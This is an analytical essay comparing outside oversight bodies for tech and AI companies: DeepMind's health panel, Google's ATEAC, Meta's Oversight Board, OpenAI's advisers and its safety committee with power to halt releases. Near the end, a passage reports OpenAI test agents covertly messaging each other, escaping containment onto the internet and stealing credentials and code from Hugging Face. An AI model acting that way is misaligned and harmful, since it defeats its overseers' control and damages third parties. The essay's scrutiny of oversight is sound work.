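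In July 2017, within days of the panel's report, the Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind the records for testing. The Commissioner agreed with Wainman that DeepMind was a processor, so the panel had got the law right. But the panel had no authority to examine the Royal Free and did not discuss the transfer with it, so patients had to rely on the regulator to learn that the hospital had broken the law. DeepMind was more critical of itself than the panel's lawyer had been. It said it had been wrong to concentrate on tools for doctors and nurses and neglect its accountability to patients and the public.

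Within DeepMind Health, the panel could see nearly everything except confidential patient data. Its members could not judge computer security themselves, so they hired First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks testing the app, the servers and the data centre. It found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The members also commissioned specialists to study whether the products would help patients and whether tired or hurried staff could use the app safely.

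Being able to request any document did not guarantee that the reviewers understood DeepMind's work. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reported that reviewers at a press briefing seemed unsure how the company applied AI techniques to health data. The nine reviewers had other jobs, and they had to know which documents to ask for and what the answers meant. They did their best work when they paid specialists to investigate.

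Google planned much narrower access. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, recalled that she and the other council members were to spend their first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. The meeting would have taken a whole day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them all year. Questioning a policy before it takes effect is useful, and a day is enough to find serious faults in one. But with about four days a year, the council would have seen only what Google brought to it, even though Walker said Google wanted to "see what agenda they want to set" (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*).

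The dispute at Axon shows that when a company controls the agenda, it can announce a product between the board's twice-yearly meetings, before the board can comment. Meta's board has an easier task because it can see the posts it judges, but it depends on Meta's answers for everything else. Yoshino called the board's view of Meta's operations a keyhole, though a better view than any other outsider has.

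### Freedom to publish

DeepMind asked the health panel's members to sign a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement. Suleyman admitted that his lawyers "took a little more convincing". The members could speak to journalists whenever they liked, and DeepMind had no say over their annual report. They published the security findings in full, including the weaknesses. Huppert, the chair, wrote in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same, and was told it didn't need to because it knew its software was secure. From 2018, the panel agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything it published outside the annual report, which gave DeepMind time to prepare a reply but no power to block publication.

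This freedom had a drawback that nobody seems to have foreseen. The reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreement and could publish anything they learned. DeepMind therefore could not tell them what was happening at Alphabet, which would later decide the panel's future, or share matters covered by its agreements with others. Huppert saw this as one of the limits of the panel's design.

A frontier lab would face a sharper version of the same trade-off, because its secrets include unreleased models and security flaws that criminals could use. It could show reviewers this material under a narrow confidentiality clause and leave them free to publish their conclusions. The clause's wording would be very important, because a company could stretch "security" to cover most embarrassing facts.

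VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) reported that Google would encourage its council members to share "generalizable learnings", with a summary report due by the end of the year. A general lesson about face recognition is less useful to the public than a statement that a particular Google policy has a gap. Axon's reviewers made their objection public by resigning, whereas members of Meta's board can criticise the company and keep their seats. The founding member who wrote for Just Security had publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation. The board also publishes its reasons with each decision, and a committee tracks how Meta responds to the board's recommendations.

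### Protection from being dissolved

In June 2018 the health panel considered what its work would be worth if DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, changed course. It asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, how much a new chief executive could undo, and whether the commitments that went beyond the law could "all be ended". The panel urged the company to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways to make its public promises survive a change of leaders or a decision by its owners. DeepMind's founders were still negotiating with Google for independence at the time, but eventually failed.

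Five months later, Google took over the health division. Research went back to DeepMind's main laboratory, and the applied work, including Streams, went to Google Health. The team formally moved in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019). According to Huppert, neither part used an equivalent panel afterwards. The unit the panel reviewed no longer existed, so no one had to abolish the panel or explain why its criticism had become unwelcome. The reorganisation may have had nothing to do with the panel, but a promise of outside review that covers only one division can end whenever the company reorganises.

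Google's council had no protection from being closed either, and it lasted nine days. A rule against closing Axon's board would not have saved it, because its members left. Leaving was their only means of protest, and it also ended their review.

Meta's Oversight Board has survived at least one decision that could have badly hurt the company. It ordered Meta to take down a video in which, the board found, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, incited violence against his opponents. Meta had disagreed, and Yoshino feared that Hun Sen might respond by banning Facebook from the country, but Meta complied. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, said that executives had once tried to kill the project but later came to value it. She said Meta's policy staff liked having thoughtful people do difficult work for them.

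That is some protection, but it is uncertain, because a company that keeps reviewers because they are useful can change its mind when they no longer are. The trust is a firmer safeguard until its money runs out, at which point the board needs Meta to pay again.

### Sergey Brin's objection

All six parts are based on the assumption that more independence improves review. Google co-founder Sergey Brin disagreed. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Brin objected that outsiders given a platform would use it to serve their own reputations. Mallaby, who quotes the health panel's second report, agrees with Brin.

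Companies have some reason to worry about independent reviewers. Reviewers get more attention for finding a scandal than for finding that a company has done its job properly, and they lose nothing if a useful product arrives late or a hospital decides not to buy it. The more independent they are, the less a company can do to protect itself from the damage they can cause.

The panel's reports suggest that its members were not seeking fame at DeepMind's expense. The chapter-ending lists in the 2017 report contain nine commendations and seven concerns. The members also published a legal opinion that cleared the company in its worst controversy and a mostly favorable security audit. In 2018 they wrote that DeepMind's work with patients and the public had changed more than any other area, and they named problems that the company had fixed. They were more critical about Alphabet, the unclear business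 model, and a website promise that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services" when a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. These were fair questions, and the one about Alphabet looked prescient soon afterward, when Google absorbed the unit.

The panel's reports did do some harm to DeepMind's image. Huppert thought that journalists, used to reports sanitised by companies, sometimes took the panel's mild criticisms as signs of something much worse. So candid review may hurt a company's image even when the reviewers are balanced. But this problem comes from how others read the reports, and publishing more of them might have solved it. Huppert also thought that the panel lacked the time and public profile to earn people's trust.

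A reviewer's job is to criticize, and DeepMind's own managers said so at the time. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company's reply to the first report, described a year that had "not been an easy ride" but had made the company think hard about its work. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the panel's "robust challenges make us better". The changes to Streams and to the contracts are stronger evidence that the company took the criticism seriously, since companies say such things publicly whatever they think.

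Concern for their reputations can also make reviewers more accurate, which Brin's objection leaves out. The panel's members had careers outside DeepMind, and either an unfair accusation or a whitewash would have hurt them. They wrote that nobody should trust them if they became "uncritical cheerleaders". Employees who review their own company have interests too, including their salaries and prospects of promotion, and outsiders' interests at least do not all match the company's.

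### The design urged on AI labs in 2026

Yoshino and Lemos published their proposal in July 2026, in reply to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that called for both legislation and self-governance. They agreed that laws are necessary but thought legislators would always be a generation of technology behind. They therefore argued that labs should set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons.

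Several of their minimum terms correspond to the parts of independence. The company could not take back the body's funding. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The body would control its own membership, have a clear but adaptable remit, and have a duty to act. Some of its decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. They argue that even Anthropic's trust falls short of these standards, partly because its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve for only one year.

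They also want the body to judge a company by standards the company cannot rewrite for its own convenience, such as a charter it has committed to or international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses. Yoshino prefers human rights law to ethics, which he finds too subjective and too easily left to a small circle of philosophers.

The minimum terms don't include a right to inspect documents, test models or question staff, which may be the most important term for an AI lab. Reviewers of content moderation can manage without much of this access because they can read the disputed post. But a lab's most consequential choices concern models that no outsider has seen, so even a body with secure funding and permanent members could end up reviewing only what the lab chose to reveal.

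Kevin Frazier, a law professor who questioned Yoshino on the proposal in August, doubted that the expertise would transfer. A careful reader can often tell easily whether a post encourages suicide. Deciding whether to release an AI agent that might replace thousands of workers is much harder, and few people have the knowledge and time to do it. The Oversight Board also usually acts after a post has appeared, when Meta can still delete or restore it, whereas a lab cannot take back a model that the public has downloaded. The founding member who wrote for Just Security likewise concluded that review that only responds to harm is too slow for AI, so an oversight body needs the mandate and resources to anticipate risks.

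Critics of the Oversight Board have long complained that it hears only a tiny share of disputes. *Facebook’s Oversight Board makes an imperfect case for private governance*, published by Brookings, a think tank that takes donations from Facebook, added that the board's careful reasoning is hard to pass on to algorithms or to moderators who make several decisions a minute. These criticisms would apply equally to a board that reviewed individual chatbot conversations, but much less to one that reviewed model releases, because a lab has few enough of those for one body to examine the important ones.

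Brookings also objected that Facebook let the board make the final decision in difficult cases but kept the more important power to write the rules. An AI lab could similarly let outsiders rule on a few of its chatbot's refusals while deciding alone what to build and sell. Yoshino's experience partly answers this objection. He joined the board insisting on binding decisions, but now thinks its recommendations have had more effect, because many of the binding decisions only corrected obvious mistakes. For example, Meta began labelling manipulated media after the board pointed out a gap in its rules in a case about a video of Joe Biden. But Meta could have refused, and it retreated from content moderation despite public opposition from at least one member of the board.

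A more political worry is that a respectable board gives a company cover and delays regulation. Yoshino said that before he joined, he had feared becoming a "heat shield" for Meta. He has since seen no evidence that the board slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act or any other law. His point is reasonable but limited, because nobody can observe the laws that governments might have passed without the board. He prefers to compare the board with having no outside review at all, and by that standard it does well. Such a board looks worse if a company offers it as an alternative to a regulator, which Yoshino and Lemos do not propose.

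The hardest question for the proposal is why a lab would accept it. Klonick said that TikTok and other platforms had considered similar boards and decided against them because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino had hoped that other companies would join Meta's board, but they repeatedly refused. He thinks they worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read the board's published opinions for free. Yoshino is urging AI companies to act before a crisis, but he now expects that they will need one of their own before they create anything comparable.

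### The four bodies compared

| Part of independence | DeepMind Health panel, 2016–2018 | Google council, 2019 | Axon board, to 2022 | Meta Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Suleyman chose the first nine; DeepMind kept the final say on successors | Google chose all eight | Axon's directors chose the first members | Meta chose many of the first members; the board now recruits its own |
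| Removal | One-year appointments, later extendable to about three years | Members were to serve for 2019 only | Nine of 11 members resigned | Three-year terms, renewable twice |
| Pay | Unpaid at first, then £6,157 a year; £50,000 annual budget from DeepMind | Unpaid | $5,000 a year and $5,000 a meeting, from Axon | Salaries through a trust, with Meta as sole funder |
| Access to information | Wide within DeepMind Health, but not at Alphabet level | Planned review of a draft policy on face recognition | No consultation before the drone announcement | Disputed posts, and a limited view of Meta's operations |
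| Freedom to publish | Free to publish; five working days' notice from 2018 | General lessons and a year-end summary planned | Members resigned publicly | Published decisions, and Meta must answer recommendations |
| Protection from being dissolved | None; ended when Google absorbed the unit | None; Google cancelled it after nine days | Effectively ended when most members left | Several years' funding in advance, but renewal depends on Meta |

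## Advice a company may decline: expert councils and public consultation

In a consultation, the company keeps the decision for itself, however independent the people it asks may be.

A company can consult named experts, who know the subject and stake their reputations on their advice but represent only themselves. It can ask the general public, usually through a survey or an online discussion, to learn what many people would accept, including people who have thought little about the matter. Or it can ask a group the decision will affect, such as teenagers or a profession. Its members may foresee problems that experts miss, but it is often unclear who can speak for the whole group.

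How much expert councils and public consultations can achieve depends on what the company asks, when it asks, and whether it has to respond. They can influence far more if the company asks whether to sell a product than if it asks how to word the warning label. The company can change a plan more easily before announcing it, because afterwards it would have to reverse itself publicly. If it doesn't have to respond to the advice, outsiders may never learn that it received a warning.

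### OpenAI's well-being council

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, which had first met in full the week before. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), its members would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Many of the members had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls, helping it choose which to build first and how to word the message a parent gets when a teenager may be in distress.

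Hours after the announcement, chief executive Sam Altman surprised his staff by writing on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. In a post quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, he wrote that OpenAI could relax its restrictions safely because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". His claim concerned the council's own subject, but OpenAI did not mention erotica when it introduced the council.

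OpenAI had already raised the idea in May 2024, in a document on how its models should behave. The document said the company was exploring whether to allow erotica "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write it, told NPR that OpenAI hoped to start a conversation (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI therefore had 17 months to consult a panel of psychologists on the question before Altman promised the feature.

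In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on what it now called adult mode. All the members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They said that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways around the age limit. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. OpenAI had no duty to respond publicly to the warnings, and the public learned of them from the newspaper two months later.

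OpenAI had a serious argument for allowing erotic chat. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman compared the feature to an R-rated film and wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". Psychologists can predict what erotic chat may do to vulnerable people, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other adults may take. OpenAI could have accepted all of the council's predictions about adults and still reasonably launched the feature. The warning about minors is harder to answer because Altman's argument assumed that OpenAI could keep them out.

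### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI planned to keep minors out of adult mode mainly by using AI to predict users' ages, without requiring identity documents from everyone. At one point the system misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Applied to all of the roughly 100 million teenagers who were using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would have let in about 12 million. OpenAI said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. A company can reduce this error by treating doubtful cases as minors, but then it shuts out more adults or has to ask them for proof of age.

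The models were also hard to control. OpenAI had trained them to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on material that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described these problems, citing a Financial Times report. It put the age system's error rate at about 10 percent of users, which may not measure the same thing as the Journal's figure for minors.

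The launch slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it told the Journal it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company now said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. It cited a lack of hard data, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

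The technical faults are probably enough to explain the postponements. The December date had passed before the council gave its warning, so the warning could not have caused the first delay. The warning also did not make OpenAI drop the plan in January. In mid-March, according to Tangermann, the company still hoped to launch in about a month.

OpenAI seems to have stopped trying more because of its business priorities than because of technical faults. In the same week, it closed Sora, its video generator, and turned its attention to productivity tools. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Employees asked what erotica had to do with the company's mission. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* described the investors' criticism and the internal resistance as reportedly decisive.

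The best evidence for the council's influence is that OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachment, which was the council's main worry and which OpenAI had not given as a reason for the earlier delays. But a company dropping a product for commercial reasons may prefer to talk about research. The council could also have had an indirect effect, because the Journal published the council's warning after the March postponement and before OpenAI decided to shelve the feature. Investors and employees who already disliked the plan could then cite OpenAI's own advisers, though none of the reports shows that they did. If the council had approved adult mode in January, OpenAI would probably still have missed its March date, but it might have found it easier to continue the project.

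In September 2026, the adult content feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI kept consulting the council on other matters. A month after the January meeting, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working with the council on a feature that lets adults name someone to alert if they may need support. Members also reviewed a guide for families, according to Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website.

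By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members, down from eight. One of the two missing was Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist. By August she was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). That announcement mentioned more than 260 mental health experts who work with the company, but not the council. Johansen may well have more influence as an employee than she had as one of eight advisers, but she is no longer an outsider, and the council has lost a member who knew the subject well.

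### Advice that OpenAI took

OpenAI has changed its models on experts' advice when the advice helped with something it already wanted to do. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that this work reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. That is a larger change than most ethics boards can show, although OpenAI set the standards and measured the result. The experts were also answering a practical question when the company could use the answer.

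OpenAI was slower to act on advice that might make people use ChatGPT less. A study it carried out with the MIT Media Lab found troubling signs among heavy users, which gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. ChatGPT now has such reminders.

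OpenAI did not need strong evidence to try a reminder to take a break, because one is easy to add and remove. The doubts about the study may still have been reasonable.

### DeepMind Ethics and Society

DeepMind used outside experts differently in October 2017, when it opened a research unit called DeepMind Ethics and Society. Its leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society prepare for AI's effects. Wired reported that it had about eight employees and six unpaid outside fellows. The fellows included Nick Bostrom, who had defended DeepMind's secretive ethics board; the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs; and Christiana Figueres, a former head of the United Nations' climate body.

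DeepMind asked the fellows to criticise and guide the unit's research. It did not ask them to approve products or contracts, so they had no decision to influence directly. The unit did make some useful promises about research it paid for: its grants would be unrestricted, it would not try to influence the results, and it would disclose its funding when it published with outside academics.

The unit supported public discussions of AI, including a citizens' jury run by the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity. DeepMind's ethics researchers also produced work that other scholars still use. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argued that AI should be guided by fair principles that people can all endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than by one moral theory chosen as correct. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks in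 *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. One was that people might rely too much on a chatbot that seemed human, which is similar to the danger OpenAI's council raised four years later.

The unit seems to have faded away as a separate body, though its kind of research continued inside DeepMind. The fellows never published a joint report like those of the DeepMind Health panel, so outsiders cannot tell what they advised or whether anyone listened. One fellow, James Manyika, joined Google as a senior vice president in 2022. The unit's published papers show that a company can pay for good ethical research, but nearly all of the authors were employees, and DeepMind could follow or ignore their conclusions.

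### Asking the public

Experts can say how a model is likely to affect people, but they are less able to say how it should handle contested questions such as abortion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried asking the public.

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it.

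*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method used by one of the funded teams. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to three difficult requests, including one from a girl considering an abortion. It asked each person what they would want the model to pay attention to, and turned the answer into a short description of a value. Other participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in that situation. The team combined these judgements into a map that a model could learn from. About 89 percent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. That is high for such a divisive subject, but it measures satisfaction with the process, not whether a model trained on the map would treat people better.

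OpenAI set up a team in January 2024 to build on the experiments. In August 2025, the company published *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec*, about a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Participants ranked several possible answers to the same request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings, which mostly agreed. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements and declined or put off other changes.

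This survey was more closely tied to the company's decisions than the grants were, because people were in effect judging its current rules and OpenAI published what it did with the results. But OpenAI had already written the rules, and it chose the requests and decided which disagreements mattered. A survey like this can reveal that many people dislike a rule, but is much less likely to uncover a question the company never thought to ask.

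Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with a constitution, a written list of principles that the model uses to judge and correct its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that let participants write the principles themselves. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

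Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. The researchers kept statements that had wide support in every group, removed duplicates, and reworded the rest as principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability.

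Anthropic's products changed much less. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. One principle is a small result from 1,127 statements, but few consultations lead to any change that can be traced to them. The method also had limits that a larger sample would not fix. The participants were all American, although people use Claude in many countries. Keeping only what every group supported removed most of the contested questions, where a company most needs to know whose view it is adopting.

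### Philosophers, clergy and affected groups

Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the reasons for Claude's intended behaviour. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts while writing it, and would probably seek more for later versions from people in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields. Theologians and philosophers have long studied how to form good character, which is close to what the document attempts. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what any of the experts had changed, so readers cannot trace their influence on the document as they can trace the 2024 disability principle to a public vote.

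Companies have also begun to consult people whose lives or work their models affect. OpenAI's partnership with the American Psychological Association, announced in August 2026, is meant to bring together teenagers, families, clinicians and school psychologists to discuss how young people use AI and where current support fails. Teenagers can describe their own use of ChatGPT better than academic experts can. But the partners mainly plan to produce guidance for parents and clinicians, and the announcement says only that the work "can help inform" stronger safeguards.

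Mathematicians are another such group. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and within weeks it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, introduced an independent group to guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. Mathematicians are well placed to say how their field can absorb these results. The model already existed, and nobody asked the group whether OpenAI should build it. But the company was still working out how to deploy these abilities more widely, so the group's advice on deployment could arrive before OpenAI decided.

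A company can also keep an advisory group away from the main decision by choosing what to ask it. In April 2025, OpenAI convened a commission to advise its nonprofit and asked it how the company's philanthropy could address long-term problems. The commission heard from community leaders and frontline practitioners. At the time, OpenAI was negotiating over how much control the nonprofit would keep over the business, which mattered more to its mission than any grant did.

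### Whether advice without power is decoration

Critics of such bodies think companies use them mainly as decoration, a practice often called ethics washing. OpenAI's treatment of its well-being council gives this view a good deal of support. The company presented the council as evidence of care, promised erotica the same day, and told the members it would go ahead whatever they thought. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the council could not halt a release.

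Carozza and Nossel (2025) made a related complaint in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, a month before the council gave its warning. Both belong to Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in stronger bodies, but their points are easy to check. They noted that OpenAI called the council "non-binding", and that all but one of its members were based in North America while people used the company's products in more than 150 countries. They wrote that credible consultation requires money, shared data, safeguards for independence and a willingness to follow advice that requires a sacrifice.

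The case for advisory bodies is that their advice can make ignoring a danger riskier for a company. Once experts have warned it about a specific harm, the company can no longer say that nobody foresaw it. If the harm then happens, victims' lawyers can ask what the company knew, and journalists can report that it was warned. Managers who expect this should become more cautious, even though the advisers cannot order them to do anything.

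OpenAI had reason to think this way in March 2026. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among the main risks to its business in an investor document. A recorded, unanimous warning about emotional dependence would have looked very bad in the next case.

But this mechanism needs things that the council did not control. Somebody had to leak the warning, a newspaper had to print it, and courts, investors or customers had to be able to punish the company. The danger also had to be specific enough for people to recognise later. A warning about a slow or widely shared harm, such as a gradual loss of jobs, would meet few of these conditions. Public surveys meet even fewer, because they record what a majority prefers rather than make predictions that could come true and embarrass someone. They are useful when they tell a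 company something it did not know, which depends almost entirely on whether the company wants to learn.

On the evidence so far, advice fairly often changes how companies do things, but it changes whether they do them only when someone other than the advisers can penalize a refusal. A company that wanted more from its advisers could let them publish their warnings and promise a written reply before launch. The company would still make the decision. With both steps in place, the public could have read the council's objections to adult mode in January, without a leak.

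## The power to stop a release: OpenAI's boards and Anthropic's trust

Unlike OpenAI's well-being council, a reviewer with binding power can make decisions that the company is not free to disregard. But that power is of little use unless the people who hold it hear of a problem in time, can agree on what to do, and have the cooperation of the company's managers and staff. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss their chief executive and did so in November 2023, but he was reinstated within a week because almost nobody at the company would accept the decision.

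### The firing of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed the directors to reinstate him, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. If they had gone, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

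An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the firing. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review added that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. However, heise's *OpenAI founds independent body*, a September 2024 news article, linked the dismissal to complaints by employees and directors about safety at the company, and Stokel-Walker describes the causes as still contested.

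The episode shows that a board's legal right to make a decision can fail when the people affected refuse to accept it. Employees had money at stake in OpenAI's growth, and the board had told them too little to judge whether its decision was right. If the review is right, the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to stop one.

The directors had also used their most drastic power. When a board asks for three more weeks of testing, nobody loses a job and employees don't have to choose between the board and their leader, so a narrow power over releases may be easier to use than the power to fire. But a long halt to an important product would cost employees and investors a lot of money, and they might react much as they did in 2023.

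### A committee with power over releases

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with Altman among its first members. He was still on it that August, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining. A month later OpenAI turned the committee into an oversight body with the power to stop a release. Kolter became its chair, and the other members were the lawyer Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Adam D'Angelo, who had been an OpenAI director since 2018. heise questioned how a committee made up entirely of OpenAI directors could be independent of OpenAI.

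The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee firmer legal backing. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and both asked for commitments in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the committee part of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, rather than the company. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company and the foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

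The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive the information the company's directors regularly get, as well as anything else they see about AI safety. The foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

These terms are stronger than an ordinary contract between a company and its ethics board, because a public official is a party to them. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. California could sue if OpenAI ignored an order from the committee, but only if someone told the attorney general. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

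The memorandum gives the committee both a right of approval and a right to halt. If members cannot agree, a release that needs their approval is blocked, but one that they must act to halt goes ahead. The contract that would show how the two rights fit together is not public. OpenAI has also not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring.

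Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. But in September 2026 the framework still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework did not reflect the split between the foundation and the company, or the committee's own power to stop a deployment.

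### What the committee has done with its power

Kolter gave the only detailed public account on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also held up a release. He said nobody had pushed back.

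Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most oversight bodies can offer, because he gave it in court and the delays concerned actual products. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. There is no public case of the committee halting a release that Altman was determined to make.

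A committee that can only stop releases can do nothing about harm that occurs during testing. In July 2026, during internal tests, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and got onto the internet. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

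On paper, the committee's authority is wider than that and covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them. The committee could therefore have insisted on closer supervision of the tests. There had been warning signs since May, when a team noticed agents leaving each other messages but did not understand what they meant. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about this or about the earlier failures to contain its agents. After the attack, the company said the committee would oversee the investigation.

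The committee also seems to have few people to help it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had hired anybody to help it oversee the company. The foundation appears to use less help than it is entitled to, since the memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, testified in the same trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

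### Two boards with mostly the same members

Taylor also chairs the company's board. By September 2026, nine people sat on both boards, including Altman. Directors who serve on both must consider only the mission on questions of safety, but must weigh shareholders' returns on most other business. The memorandum requires annual training on how to keep these duties separate. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

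OpenAI's most recent directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, added to the worry when they joined both boards in July 2026, because each runs a business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

Both attorneys general had asked for more separation between the two boards within a year. Delaware wanted at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano attends meetings of the company's board as an observer without a vote, and his appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's condition was slightly different. It called for another "current" director to serve only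 on the foundation's board, which, read strictly, would have required an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board.

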